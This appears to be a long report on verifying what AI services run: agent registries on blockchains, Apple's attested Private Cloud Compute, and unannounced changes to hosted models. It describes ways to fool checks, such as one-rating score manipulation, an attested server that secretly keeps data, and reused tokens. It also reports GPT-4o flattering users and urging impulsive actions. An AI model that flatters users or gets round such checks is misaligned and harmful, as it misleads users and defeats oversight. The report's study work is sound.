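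Ethereum's draft of ERC-8004 required an agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it, which would have let agents shut out unhappy clients. The draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100. In the version that went live, anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can post a rating, even if they have never used the agent, and the score can be almost any number.

A single rating can therefore ruin an average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of v changes the average to (nm + v) / (n + 1). To bring the average to a target t, an attacker needs v = (n + 1)t − nm. The agent with the most ratings in the study had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

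Limiting scores to 100 would help only a little. An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 would need only five more scores of 100 to reach 90. The median cost of posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base, so the five would cost less than two cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, because an attacker would then need about half of all the ratings to control the result.

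Ethereum's draft of ERC-8004 states that fake accounts can inflate ratings and that other companies are expected to build systems that select reliable reviewers. It does not tell anyone to trust the raw average. This division of labour is reasonable, but Xiong and colleagues found no such general system in place. They also found that at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came without proof of payment or a link to a task, so a company that built such a system would have little evidence to work with.

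### Why the totals differ

Other researchers have counted registrations at different times and from different sources. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) covers only Ethereum. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its totals from a public service that tracks the registries. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), later updated with data to September 2026, counts registrations in blockchain data. *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) provides a running counter.

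| Source | Date in 2026 | Blockchains | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 13 May | 3 | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 | 173,473 |
| OB-David | 9 June | 1 | About 34,000 | Not covered | Not covered | About 34,000 |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 August | 26 | 29,172 | 238,206 | 40,591 | 386,665 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 September | 16 | 50,657 | 324,450 | 80,641 | 530,266 |
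| Lehmann | Late November | 12 named | Not given | Not named | Not given | 1,172,447 |

Most of the growth between May and September came from BNB Smart Chain, so a total that includes it can be several times larger than one that does not. Differences in date and in the blockchains covered do not explain all the differences between counts. Jin and colleagues' August figures for Ethereum and Base are lower than Xiong and colleagues' May figures, although old registrations remain on the blockchain, so the tracking service probably left some out.

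The latest total is more than double the September figure, even though Lehmann's list of blockchains does not include BNB Smart Chain. Lehmann does not explain the increase, which makes this total the hardest to interpret. Only 87,754 of the registrations, or 7.5%, had a working file address.

Shen and colleagues found two patterns behind the large registration numbers. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 accounts registered an average of 1.2 agents each, possibly because people opened many accounts in the hope of receiving free tokens. On Avalanche, another blockchain, 54 accounts registered an average of 33.5 agents each. Limiting registrations per account would prevent the pattern on Avalanche but not the one on BNB Smart Chain.

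Despite these differences, the studies agree that few registered agents are used much. OB-David found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had never received a rating, which matches Xiong and colleagues' figures. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found many registrations but little activity outside a small group of agents. Some agents may be used without leaving traces on a blockchain, so a missing rating does not prove that an agent is unused.

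### The case for having no keeper

Supporters of on-chain registries mainly claim that nobody can refuse a registration, everybody can see when it happened, and the record outlasts the company that made it.

Registration on ERC-8004 is largely open. A developer does not need permission from a regulator or a website, which would appeal to someone whose government or competitor controlled the alternatives. But nobody turns away empty entries either, and there are thousands of them, so users need search tools to filter them out. The companies that run those tools become gatekeepers in practice. On SingularityNET's marketplace, according to Built on Cardano, users search services that somebody has already approved.

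Public timestamps are a stronger advantage. Liu could date the first registration on Ethereum to 10:31:11 UTC on 29 January, and no company could later change that date. But the timestamp only shows when the owner recorded a change. Brightmoor could install new weights in March and not register them until June. A signed entry in Sigstore's log also provides a public date and doesn't require cryptocurrency, but the log cannot be searched by model name. ERC-8004 at least gives each agent one number under which to collect its history.

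The third claim is only partly true. If Brightmoor went bankrupt, nobody could delete its past transactions, whereas its Hugging Face repository would last only as long as its owner and Hugging Face kept it. The registration files are less durable. Of the 72 readable files that Liu found, 59 were on ordinary websites, and two of these had already disappeared when Liu tried to archive them. Liu deposited copies of the other 57 in a university archive, together with 13 files from IPFS and the blockchain, and published their hashes. These copies were the files' best protection, although the record was supposed to need no keeper.

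*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues more modestly that a blockchain can make particular claims auditable but doesn't remove the need for trust. This seems right for model registries too. A blockchain could settle a dispute over when Brightmoor registered a hash, but, like Sigstore's log, it couldn't settle one over which model was running.

### Fees, lost keys and mistakes

Fees are a minor problem for serious companies. If an update costs cents, Brightmoor can afford to register every new prompt. But fees low enough for honest developers are also low enough for people with thousands of fake accounts. Ethereum had the third-highest number of registrations among the blockchains that Shen and colleagues studied, even though it is by far the most expensive. They suggest requiring a deposit, which would make each fake identity more expensive, or proof that a real person is behind each rating. Both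 would bring back some of the barriers that the standard's designers wanted to remove.

Keys are a more serious risk for a small company. An Ethereum account has no password reset, so if the only employee with Brightmoor's key lost it, the company could no longer change Sortwell's pointer or transfer the token to Castellan. If the file was on Brightmoor's own website, the least trustworthy place to store it, the company could still edit it there. If it was on IPFS, the registry would keep pointing to the old description. Theft would be worse than loss, because a thief could use the key to redirect customers to a different service or transfer the token to another account.

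Brightmoor can reduce both risks by appointing a second authorised operator, or by putting the token in a contract that requires two out of three keys. The contract protects better against theft, because one stolen key would not be enough to make changes. Either measure has to be in place before the company loses its key.

A blockchain registry keeps mistakes on record even after they are corrected. If Brightmoor registered the wrong hash, it could add the right one, and readers would see both with their dates. This is better for an accident investigation than overwriting the mistake, but it is less fair to someone who has received a false review. ERC-8004 lets reviewers revoke their ratings, but a revoked rating stays on record, marked as withdrawn. If a hostile reviewer refuses to revoke a rating, the agent's owner can post a reply but cannot remove it.

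### The right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in many cases, to have their data erased. Registries of AI services contain some personal data, because freelance developers register agents under their own names, and an account number is personal data if somebody can link it to an individual. Liu found email addresses in some agents' files and removed them from the published tables, but the original files remained available to anyone who followed the pointers.

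When the file is stored inside the pointer, as it is for most agents on BNB Smart Chain, any developer's name or email address in it stays on the blockchain permanently. The owner can replace the file but cannot delete the old version.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, addressed this conflict in draft guidelines opened for consultation in April 2025. It advised organisations not to store personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data-protection principles. It also rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting data, since an organisation that chooses a blockchain should plan for deletion from the start. The board warned that an organisation that has not done so might have to delete the whole blockchain to comply. That is conceivable for a private blockchain run by a few companies, but not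 for Ethereum.

The board's main remedy is to keep personal data off the blockchain and store only a proof of it there. A plain hash may not be enough, because someone who suspects that it stands for an email address can hash a million likely addresses and look for a match. The organisation can prevent this by adding a long random secret to the data before hashing it. Once it deletes both the data and the secret, nobody can connect the remaining hash to a person.

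SingularityNET follows only part of this advice. It stores descriptions off the blockchain, so Brightmoor can delete its own copy of one. But an ordinary content address contains no secret, so anyone who has kept the file can still match it to the transaction, and Brightmoor cannot force other computers on IPFS to delete their copies.

Cryptographers have also proposed blockchains that can be edited. In a 2017 design by Ateniese, Magri and colleagues, the holder of a special key can replace the contents of an old block without changing its hash. This would make erasure possible, but it would also give one party control over the records, which on-chain registries are supposed to avoid. Splitting the key among several organisations would reduce that danger, provided they did not all answer to the same company.

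Someone also has to handle the requests. SingularityNET is an identifiable organisation that people can write to. ERC-8004 has authors, but no company runs its registries the way Hugging Face runs its website. The most obvious person to ask is the owner who posted the data, who may be known only by an account number.

Erasure also conflicts with accountability, because deleting an old description to protect a developer's privacy can remove evidence a tenant needs. European law allows organisations to keep personal data they need for legal claims, but it does not stop a company from deleting a file before anyone has made a claim. A registry could avoid most of the conflict by keeping personal details and technical history in separate files. Brightmoor could then erase a former employee's name and email address while keeping the dates and hashes of Sortwell's weights and prompts.

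## Apple's log of the software that serves its AI

An entry on a blockchain or in Sigstore's log shows what a developer has registered, but the developer's servers may be running something else. Apple has solved much of this problem for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that answer Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple lists the servers' software in a public append-only log, and its devices send data to a server only after verifying that it is running a listed release. This gives good evidence about the server software but much weaker evidence about the AI model it runs.

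### How a device checks a server

The servers have to read a request to answer it, so Apple cannot use the end-to-end encryption that protects iMessage. Instead, users' devices check the servers through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explained this when the company introduced the system in June 2024.

On Apple's own servers, attestation depends on the Secure Enclave, a security processor that iPhones also have. The process has six steps:

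1. Apple prepares a new release of the server software and publishes its measurements, which are hashes of the code, in the log.
2. A server starts up and loads the release. It can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add more code while it is running.
3. The server presents an attestation of its measurements, along with a public key. The Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying the matching secret key.
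4. A user's iPhone asks for a server. Another company's relay hides the iPhone's internet address, and Apple's system suggests a few available servers without knowing who the user is.
5. The iPhone checks each server's certificate, which shows that the hardware is genuine, and compares the attested measurements with the releases in the log.
6. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it. The server that handles the request sends back an answer and deletes the user's data.

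When a request needs several servers, a server checks the attestations of the others on the iPhone's behalf, according to the contents list of Apple's security guide. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded the list in 2026.

Step 5 works like a browser that refuses a website certificate missing from the public logs. Apple can impose this rule on its own because it makes the devices as well as the server software.

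### What happens to an unlogged release

Suppose somebody at Apple prepares a release that secretly copies users' requests, gets it signed, and leaves it out of the log. Servers could load it, but their attestations would not match any listed release. Users' devices would therefore not encrypt requests for those servers, and the servers would have no requests to copy. If Apple installed the release on every server, PCC would stop working.

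Apple could instead add the release to the log, but it could not later remove the entry without being detected. It has promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. Outsiders could therefore see the hash of a malicious release up to 90 days before they could examine the program.

In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small simulation of these checks. When they removed one server's measurement from the simulated log, the client rejected that server. This confirms that the rule works as designed, but not that Apple's devices follow it. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence about the devices. They reverse-engineered the software on iPhones and Macs and found that the program that sends requests to PCC also validates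 the server's attestation.

### Weights, filters and prompts

Apple has committed to publishing the measurements of "all code running on PCC". This wording does not clearly include model weights, which are data. Apple gives model files the same integrity protection as code, which should stop an intruder from altering them on a server, but its description of the log does not mention a hash for each model.

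The difference matters because servers often load weights separately from the rest of their software. Tinfoil, a smaller company that also offers attested AI servers, says its processors do not measure the weights because the server loads them from disk after it has started. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an attack that swaps a model's weights while the software is loading them.

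Apple's security guide has a chapter on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour between restarts, according to ConductAtlas's copy of the contents. An appendix lists the programs whose settings Apple can update while they are running. Apple may therefore be able to change some behaviour without a new release. Husain and Nguyen likewise tell reviewers to examine weights, configuration and data-only packages, because checking the code is not enough.

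At least some of the model's instructions come from the user's device. A request contains the prompt, the name of the requested model and settings, and Dittmar and colleagues changed the system prompt from their own computer. If Apple changed such an instruction in an iPhone update, the change would not need to appear in the server log.

| Part of the service | What Apple has disclosed | Could the log date a change? |
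|---|---|---|
| Operating system and server programs | The log contains measurements of all code | Yes, to the release that introduced it |
| Model weights | They have the same integrity protection as code | Only if a logged release identifies them |
| Settings and assets that can change between restarts | Apple can update some of them on a running server | Unclear |
| Safety filters | They have no chapter of their own in the security guide | Only if they are part of the logged code |
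| Instructions to the model | At least some arrive with the request | Not for instructions from the device |

An outsider who noticed that Apple's AI had started to answer differently could read the latest release notes and might find a likely cause there. But a new release may not affect the answers, which may also change between releases. The date of an entry also does not show when each server switched to the new release.

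Dittmar and colleagues faced this problem while testing the model between December 2025 and early March 2026. Apple and Google announced a new model in January, so the researchers needed to know whether the model they were testing had changed. They repeated some of their earlier questions and got the same results, which is reasonable evidence that it had not. A public, dated hash of the weights would have let them check more directly.

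It would also have helped explain why the model did noticeably worse on a standard test of general knowledge than Apple had reported, even though the researchers used the same method, giving it five worked examples first. They thought differences in their setup were the most likely reason, but could not rule out that Apple was running a slightly different model from the one it had tested.

Deleting requests protects users' privacy but makes accidents harder to investigate. If Brightmoor ran Sortwell on a system like PCC, its servers would keep no copy of the letter about the damp ceiling or of the answer. The tenant's lawyer could find out which release handled the letter on 4 October only if the housing office's own computer had saved that information. Keeping such a record is feasible, since Apple's devices keep some transparency data that their owners can read.

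### What researchers can download and test

In October 2024 Apple opened its research tools to everyone, having first given auditors and selected researchers early access. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a "virtual research environment" that runs on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use it to:

- list the releases and check that the log is consistent;
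- download the programs in each release;
- start a release on a simulated server, then modify it and look for faults;
- send requests to demonstration models.

The last item is an important limit, because a demonstration model may not be the one that answers users. Apple also offers no public interface for sending test questions to the model that does, so Dittmar and colleagues had to switch off two of macOS's security protections and write their own chat program. Each access token allowed only about 1,000 requests a day, so they collected tokens from several devices in their laboratory.

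Apple also publishes source code for some important components, including the one that creates and checks attestations and the one that filters the logs leaving a server. It pays rewards for finding serious flaws, up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets somebody run any code on a server and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover.

In August 2026, Amir (2026) reported in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* that Drinor Selmanaj had found a flaw that let an attacker write files with the highest level of access and redirect data about the AI's operation. The payment suggests that outside scrutiny works, but a server with such a flaw can still pass attestation because the log shows which release is running, not whether it is secure.

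### What the auditors checked

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it. If Apple issued a certificate for a key that it had created outside a real server, it could use that key to sign false attestations, and users' devices would accept them. Outsiders cannot watch Apple issue certificates, so Apple commissioned an audit of the process.

The accounting firm EY examined Apple's controls for the year from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. Apple issues the certificates at ceremonies attended by staff from three separate teams, and each ceremony may cover thousands of servers. A software toolkit runs five checks on every server and compares the server's measurements with the approved values from the log. Apple also checks that its offline signing machines have not issued any certificates outside a ceremony. EY concluded that the controls were effective and gave "reasonable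 assurance" that Apple had met its commitments.

This is useful evidence against the fake-server attack, but the audit was narrow. EY did not examine the AI's performance or integrity, so the report provides no assurance about which model was running or whether its answers had changed. EY also did not examine physical security at the three outside companies whose data centres Apple uses. The report is intended only for Apple's management, its business customers and members of one of its security research programmes. Others can read it, but under EY's terms they may not rely on it.

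The audit period ended five weeks before Apple announced that PCC would expand into Google's data centres.

### The extension to Google Cloud

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that some of its most demanding AI features would run on Google Cloud. The models behind these features build on technology from Google's Gemini family. The servers combine Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips with Titan, a security chip made by Google. Apple still decides which software the servers may run, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the requirements for privacy and transparency are unchanged.

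These machines do not have Apple's Secure Enclave, so Apple added two protections. The first is an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet. According to InfoQ (2026), the ledger tracks every physical component, which should make it harder to slip in a tampered machine. Apple describes the ledger as cryptographically verifiable but does not say whether the public can read it.

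Second, Apple requires attestations from at least two independent "roots of trust" for any component that could leak users' data if an attacker took it over. A root of trust is hardware that the rest of the system has to assume is genuine. If the two roots come from different companies, an attacker who stole a signing key from an Intel chip, for example, would still have to defeat Google's or NVIDIA's hardware.

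Apple made several promises about transparency in June, but it is unclear how many of them it has kept:

| Promise in June 2026 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|
| To bring in the full set of protections gradually over the summer | No confirmation that Apple has finished |
| To publish all the software for inspection | Still a future plan in InfoQ's July report |
| To provide research tools and access to live servers in a research mode | Details due "later this year" |
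| To update the security guide | No chapter named after Google Cloud in the contents list that ConductAtlas recorded |

Husain and Nguyen's November discussion of the Google servers relied only on Apple's June announcement. Google Cloud says that Apple and Google jointly developed the software that manages the machines and that it is open source, which should make at least that layer easier to inspect.

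Users may also want to know which company's data centre handled their request. A developer asked about this in June in the Apple forum thread *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, because some business customers have to keep their data in a particular region. Apple's announcement does not explain how anyone could find out.

### The lack of reproducible builds

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a binary that computers can run. A build is reproducible if anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the same binary, with the same hash. Outsiders can then study the source and know that their conclusions apply to the program on the server.

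PCC's builds are not reproducible, and Apple publishes the source for only some components. Dittmar and colleagues add that the binaries lack symbols, the labels that would show what each part of a program does. The security blog flyingpenguin objects in *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* that nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source matches the software on the servers.

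Apple answers that researchers can inspect the binaries themselves. This is partly right, because the log contains hashes of the software that actually runs, and a malicious instruction would be in the published file. But inspecting a large binary is slow, specialised work, and far fewer people can do it than can read source code.

Dittmar and colleagues found a case in which the published source code would mislead a reader about what the server does. A device uses a long-lived token to prove that it may access PCC, and in the source the server checks the token's signature. When the researchers replaced the signature with zeros, the server still accepted the token. Either the binary differed from the source or a setting had turned the check off.

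The consequences were limited, since an attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token for each request. But the researchers could use the same "one-time" token between two and five times. They could also combine tokens from two different devices, although Apple stated in its documentation that the server checked that the tokens belonged together. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

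### Trust in chip makers

PCC's critics disagree about whose hardware would be safer. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an alternative that runs on widely available hardware, calls Apple's guarantees questionable because Apple both operates the service and makes the chip used to verify it. flyingpenguin instead objects that, with the Google servers, users now have to trust NVIDIA, Intel and Google.

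Apple could undermine its own chips alone, but it would need help to forge an attestation that depends on two other companies. However, more suppliers also mean more designs, factories and software updates in which something could go wrong. Requiring two roots of trust is a sensible compromise, provided that the same mistake does not affect both.

Security flaws in this kind of hardware are common. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports the technology and praises PCC, reports that the list of known vulnerabilities grows every year. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises users to be cautious and asks providers to offer attestation of everything a system's security depends on. Apple has promised something close to this for the Google servers. It requires that outsiders be able to verify every layer of the servers' software, from the firmware to the applications, and it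 does not rely on the chips' isolation features alone.

### Apple as author and keeper of the log

Apple writes and approves the server software, keeps the log and makes the devices that check it. In principle, it could show some devices a different log, which is the split-view attack that witnesses are meant to prevent. Apple's announcements do not mention outside witnesses, although researchers can use Apple's tools to check the public log's consistency. Apple could also release an iPhone update that skips the device's check of the log.

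Apple's main answer is that PCC makes it difficult to single out a victim. The system suggests servers without identifying the user, so an attacker would have to compromise many servers to be reasonably sure of reaching a particular person, which makes discovery more likely. This argument is persuasive for an outside attacker or a rogue employee, but less so for Apple itself, which also controls the software on the user's device.

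Apple could also approve a release that misuses data. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with two simulated servers that converted photographs. Both servers were in the log, passed attestation and returned identical pictures for all 27 photographs. But one also kept a gradient, a set of numbers that training software uses to adjust a model's weights.

The gradient was enough to recover a small version of the photograph. In the simple network used, the gradient for each weight equals the pixel's value multiplied by the bias gradient, which the server also kept. If a pixel has the value 0.8 and the bias gradient is 0.5, the server stores 0.4, and dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives back 0.8. For a picture of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, the server had to store only 12,288 numbers, or about 48 kilobytes. The recovered pictures were correct to within 0.00000006 per pixel.

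The experiment does not show that Apple keeps any data, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does. It also leaves out two of PCC's defences. Apple's servers make stored data unreadable whenever they restart, and only specified kinds of log data can leave the servers. An approved release could weaken these protections, but researchers could then find the change in the published software. The result is better understood as a reason to read each release carefully, because the log does not check what the software does. Husain and Nguyen recommend that independent reviewers also verify what the software may store and where it may send data.

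### Similar systems

Meta has a comparable system for WhatsApp. According to flyingpenguin, Trail of Bits audited it in August 2025 and rated eight of its findings high severity. Each let a server pass attestation with incomplete measurements. The auditors also found that outsiders could not reproduce the server software, the same gap as in PCC. They attributed the problems to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to the underlying hardware. flyingpenguin treats the audit as a warning about Apple's Google servers, which use the same type of technology. Outsiders will need the promised software to check whether Apple avoided Meta's mistakes.

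Google's equivalent for its AI features is Private AI Compute. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google wants its servers to store information so that an assistant can continue a task on another device. A bad software release could expose more user data on a server that stores this information than on one that deletes each request. Apple is moving slightly in the same direction. Its security guide now lists an agent that carries a limited amount of information from one request to the next.

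Tinfoil's system is the most useful example for a registry because it explicitly covers the weights. The company publishes hashes of the firmware, the server software and the weights in a public file on GitHub, a code-sharing site that another company runs, and records the resulting measurements in a public append-only log. The server loads only weights that match the published hash.

If Brightmoor ran Sortwell this way, its servers could load the March weights or the June copy only after Brightmoor had published their hashes. A blockchain entry or a Sigstore signature does not limit what a server can run in this way. The log would cover the September instruction about damp only if Brightmoor stored the system prompt as part of the server software.

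## Hosted models that changed without a public record

Few providers of hosted models publish a log of what their servers run, as Apple and Tinfoil do. Customers usually know a model only by its name, and the provider decides what may change under that name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish dated lists of changes, but several changes that users noticed in 2025 and 2026 appeared late, in vague terms or not at all. Researchers have developed tests that detect changes from a service's answers, but the tests work best when the model's weights are public.

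### Fixed and moving names

Customers' software names a hosted model in each request it sends through the provider's programming interface, or API. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to change. Others are aliases, which the provider switches to a newer snapshot when it releases one. Software that uses an alias can suddenly get a new model, like software that follows the main branch on Hugging Face.

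A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to a newer one. Anthropic's snapshot names used to include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, while the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved within a week of a new release, and advised customers to use the full name in finished products. Anthropic dropped the dates with version 4.6, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot even though its name has the same format as the old alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls the belief that the new names move a "common misconception".

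OpenAI also offers both fixed and moving model names. The name gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to a snapshot, while "chat-latest" follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, but no entry identifies the snapshot behind it. In June the name followed ChatGPT's "Instant" model, but from August it followed the latest model available to paying subscribers.

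Google recommends "stable" model names for finished products and says that stable models "usually don't change". On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing gemini-3.7-flash, Google began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Google recorded the switch in its public changelog, and customers' software kept working, but a customer who did not read the changelog would have kept recording the old name beside the new model's answers. When OpenAI shuts down a model, requests to it fail, which is less convenient for customers but easier to notice.

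Google's alias gemini-flash-latest is supposed to switch to each new release in the Flash series. The changelog records switches on 21 January and 19 May 2026. Google released three more Flash models between July and September, but the changelog entries for them don't mention the alias, so a reader has to assume it switched each time.

In July 2026, Google promised to email customers two weeks before every change to the model behind a "latest" name. By October, it promised this only for breaking changes, which could stop a customer's software from working. The changelog up to 13 October does not mention the new policy.

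### Changes behind a fixed name

Even a snapshot does not keep everything that affects the answers constant. Anthropic promises not to change the weights and configuration behind a model name, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers (filters that look for dangerous content) and the method for choosing each word. It tells customers that if a previously stable model behaves unexpectedly, an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause. The page with this explanation gives no dates for such updates, so customers cannot check whether one happened the week they noticed the change.

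Anthropic's *System prompts* contains the core instructions for Claude's website and apps, with several dated entries for some models. For current models, however, Anthropic publishes only one version, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. In January 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. It announced the change in its *Model Release Notes* but did not publish the new wording.

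A service may also answer with a different model from the one the user selected. In 2025 OpenAI began sending parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a different model. ChatGPT tells users which model is active only if they ask. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that software developers whose requests resemble hacking may get answers from GPT-5.2, an older model. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's coding tool told them when this happened.

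Some entries in these logs are quite useful. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a fault that made both models worse at understanding images. It named the models and advised customers to repeat any tests that involved images. A customer with strange results from that week could then identify the fault as a possible cause.

Retirement dates are the most dependable part of the public record, probably because customers need them to keep their software running. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models, three for specialised ones, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. For example, it will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, six months after announcing the shutdown. Customers' software can read the shutdown date automatically.

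Retiring a model can also destroy evidence. If GPT-5 gave someone harmful advice in October and their lawyer began work in late December, the lawyer could no longer send the retired model the same question. OpenAI may let some developers pay for continued access to a retired model, but a lawyer could not count on this.

### Four changes and their explanations

The companies' own accounts make it possible to date four changes to hosted services and see what the public could read at the time.

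| Change | Began | Company explained it | Public record at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 24 April 2025 | 29 April, in more detail on 2 May | A release note on 25 April about "subtle changes" |
| Three faults in Claude's servers | 5 August 2025 | 17 September | None that Anthropic mentions |
| Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 | 10 January 2026 | 4 February | No entry in the release notes |
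| Three changes to Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 23 April | A notice inside the product about one of the three |

OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time under two settings because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It accidentally reduced it under a third setting as well, "Extended", which people choose for difficult questions. OpenAI then published a note about the model's personality that did not mention reasoning time. It restored the Extended setting after 25 days and described all the changes to reasoning time in a single entry.

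### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The release note for the model's April update described better handling of memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a more "proactive" style.

By the weekend, users had noticed that ChatGPT was praising them excessively and often inappropriately, Engadget reported in *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). More seriously, the model also reinforced users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

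OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again. The release notes record the update and its reversal but not Sunday's prompt change. Someone investigating a harmful answer from Monday morning would have to find it in OpenAI's later article.

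OpenAI first said on Tuesday that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it gave a fuller but still provisional account, saying it had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It thought the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check. Before launch, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it.

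OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. It has partly kept this promise. In March 2026, for instance, it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". But the release notes for that year's updates to the Instant models list improvements but no known limitations.

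In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that precisely describing how a model's behaviour had changed was still a research problem. But it could publish a version identifier and the exact time of each change without solving that problem.

### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces these reports to separate faults in the software that served the models:

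- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the figure reached 16%.
- **Corrupted answers.** A wrong setting, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely words probable. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers, and computer code could contain obvious errors.
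- **Faulty word selection.** In late August, Anthropic removed a workaround that had been hiding a fault in how its servers found the most probable next words. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

The misrouting was especially confusing because the system tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

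Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. Its tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced a status notice of 9 September that gave the dates of two faults and described both as resolved. The notice came five weeks after the misrouting began, but Anthropic still did not finish installing the routing fix on its own platforms until 16 September. On 12 September, Anthropic added in *Model output quality* (2025) that one of the faults had also affected another model, Opus 3.

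Customers could get different results from the same snapshot on the same day, depending on where they bought access. The corrupted answers did not occur on Amazon's or Google's platforms, and misrouting on Amazon's peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A month later, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* still described models with the same snapshot date as "identical across all platforms". This may well be true of the weights, but it did not reliably hold for the answers. A registry that perfectly recorded the weights' hashes would have shown no change throughout the episode.

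Anthropic also denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its account includes enough technical detail to be credible, but users had no independent record to check it against.

### Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the program around the model. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models through the API.

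On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because long pauses could make the program appear frozen. It explained this to users in the program, but many disliked the result, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic tried to save computing costs by deleting Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A coding mistake made the program delete the reasoning after every further message as well, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. This probably also used up customers' allowances faster. Anthropic fixed the mistake on 10 April.

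The last change resembles the September instruction that made Sortwell treat damp as routine. On 16 April Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to limit text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

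Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not reproduce the problems at first, and the overlapping changes looked like one general decline. Because Claude Code is a program that users install, it has version numbers. Users can now check whether they had version 2.1.101, which fixed the deleted reasoning, or 2.1.116, which had none of the three problems.

Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and better internal tools for reviewing those changes. It also promised to explain product decisions publicly, but did not commit to publishing every new prompt.

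### Model equality testing

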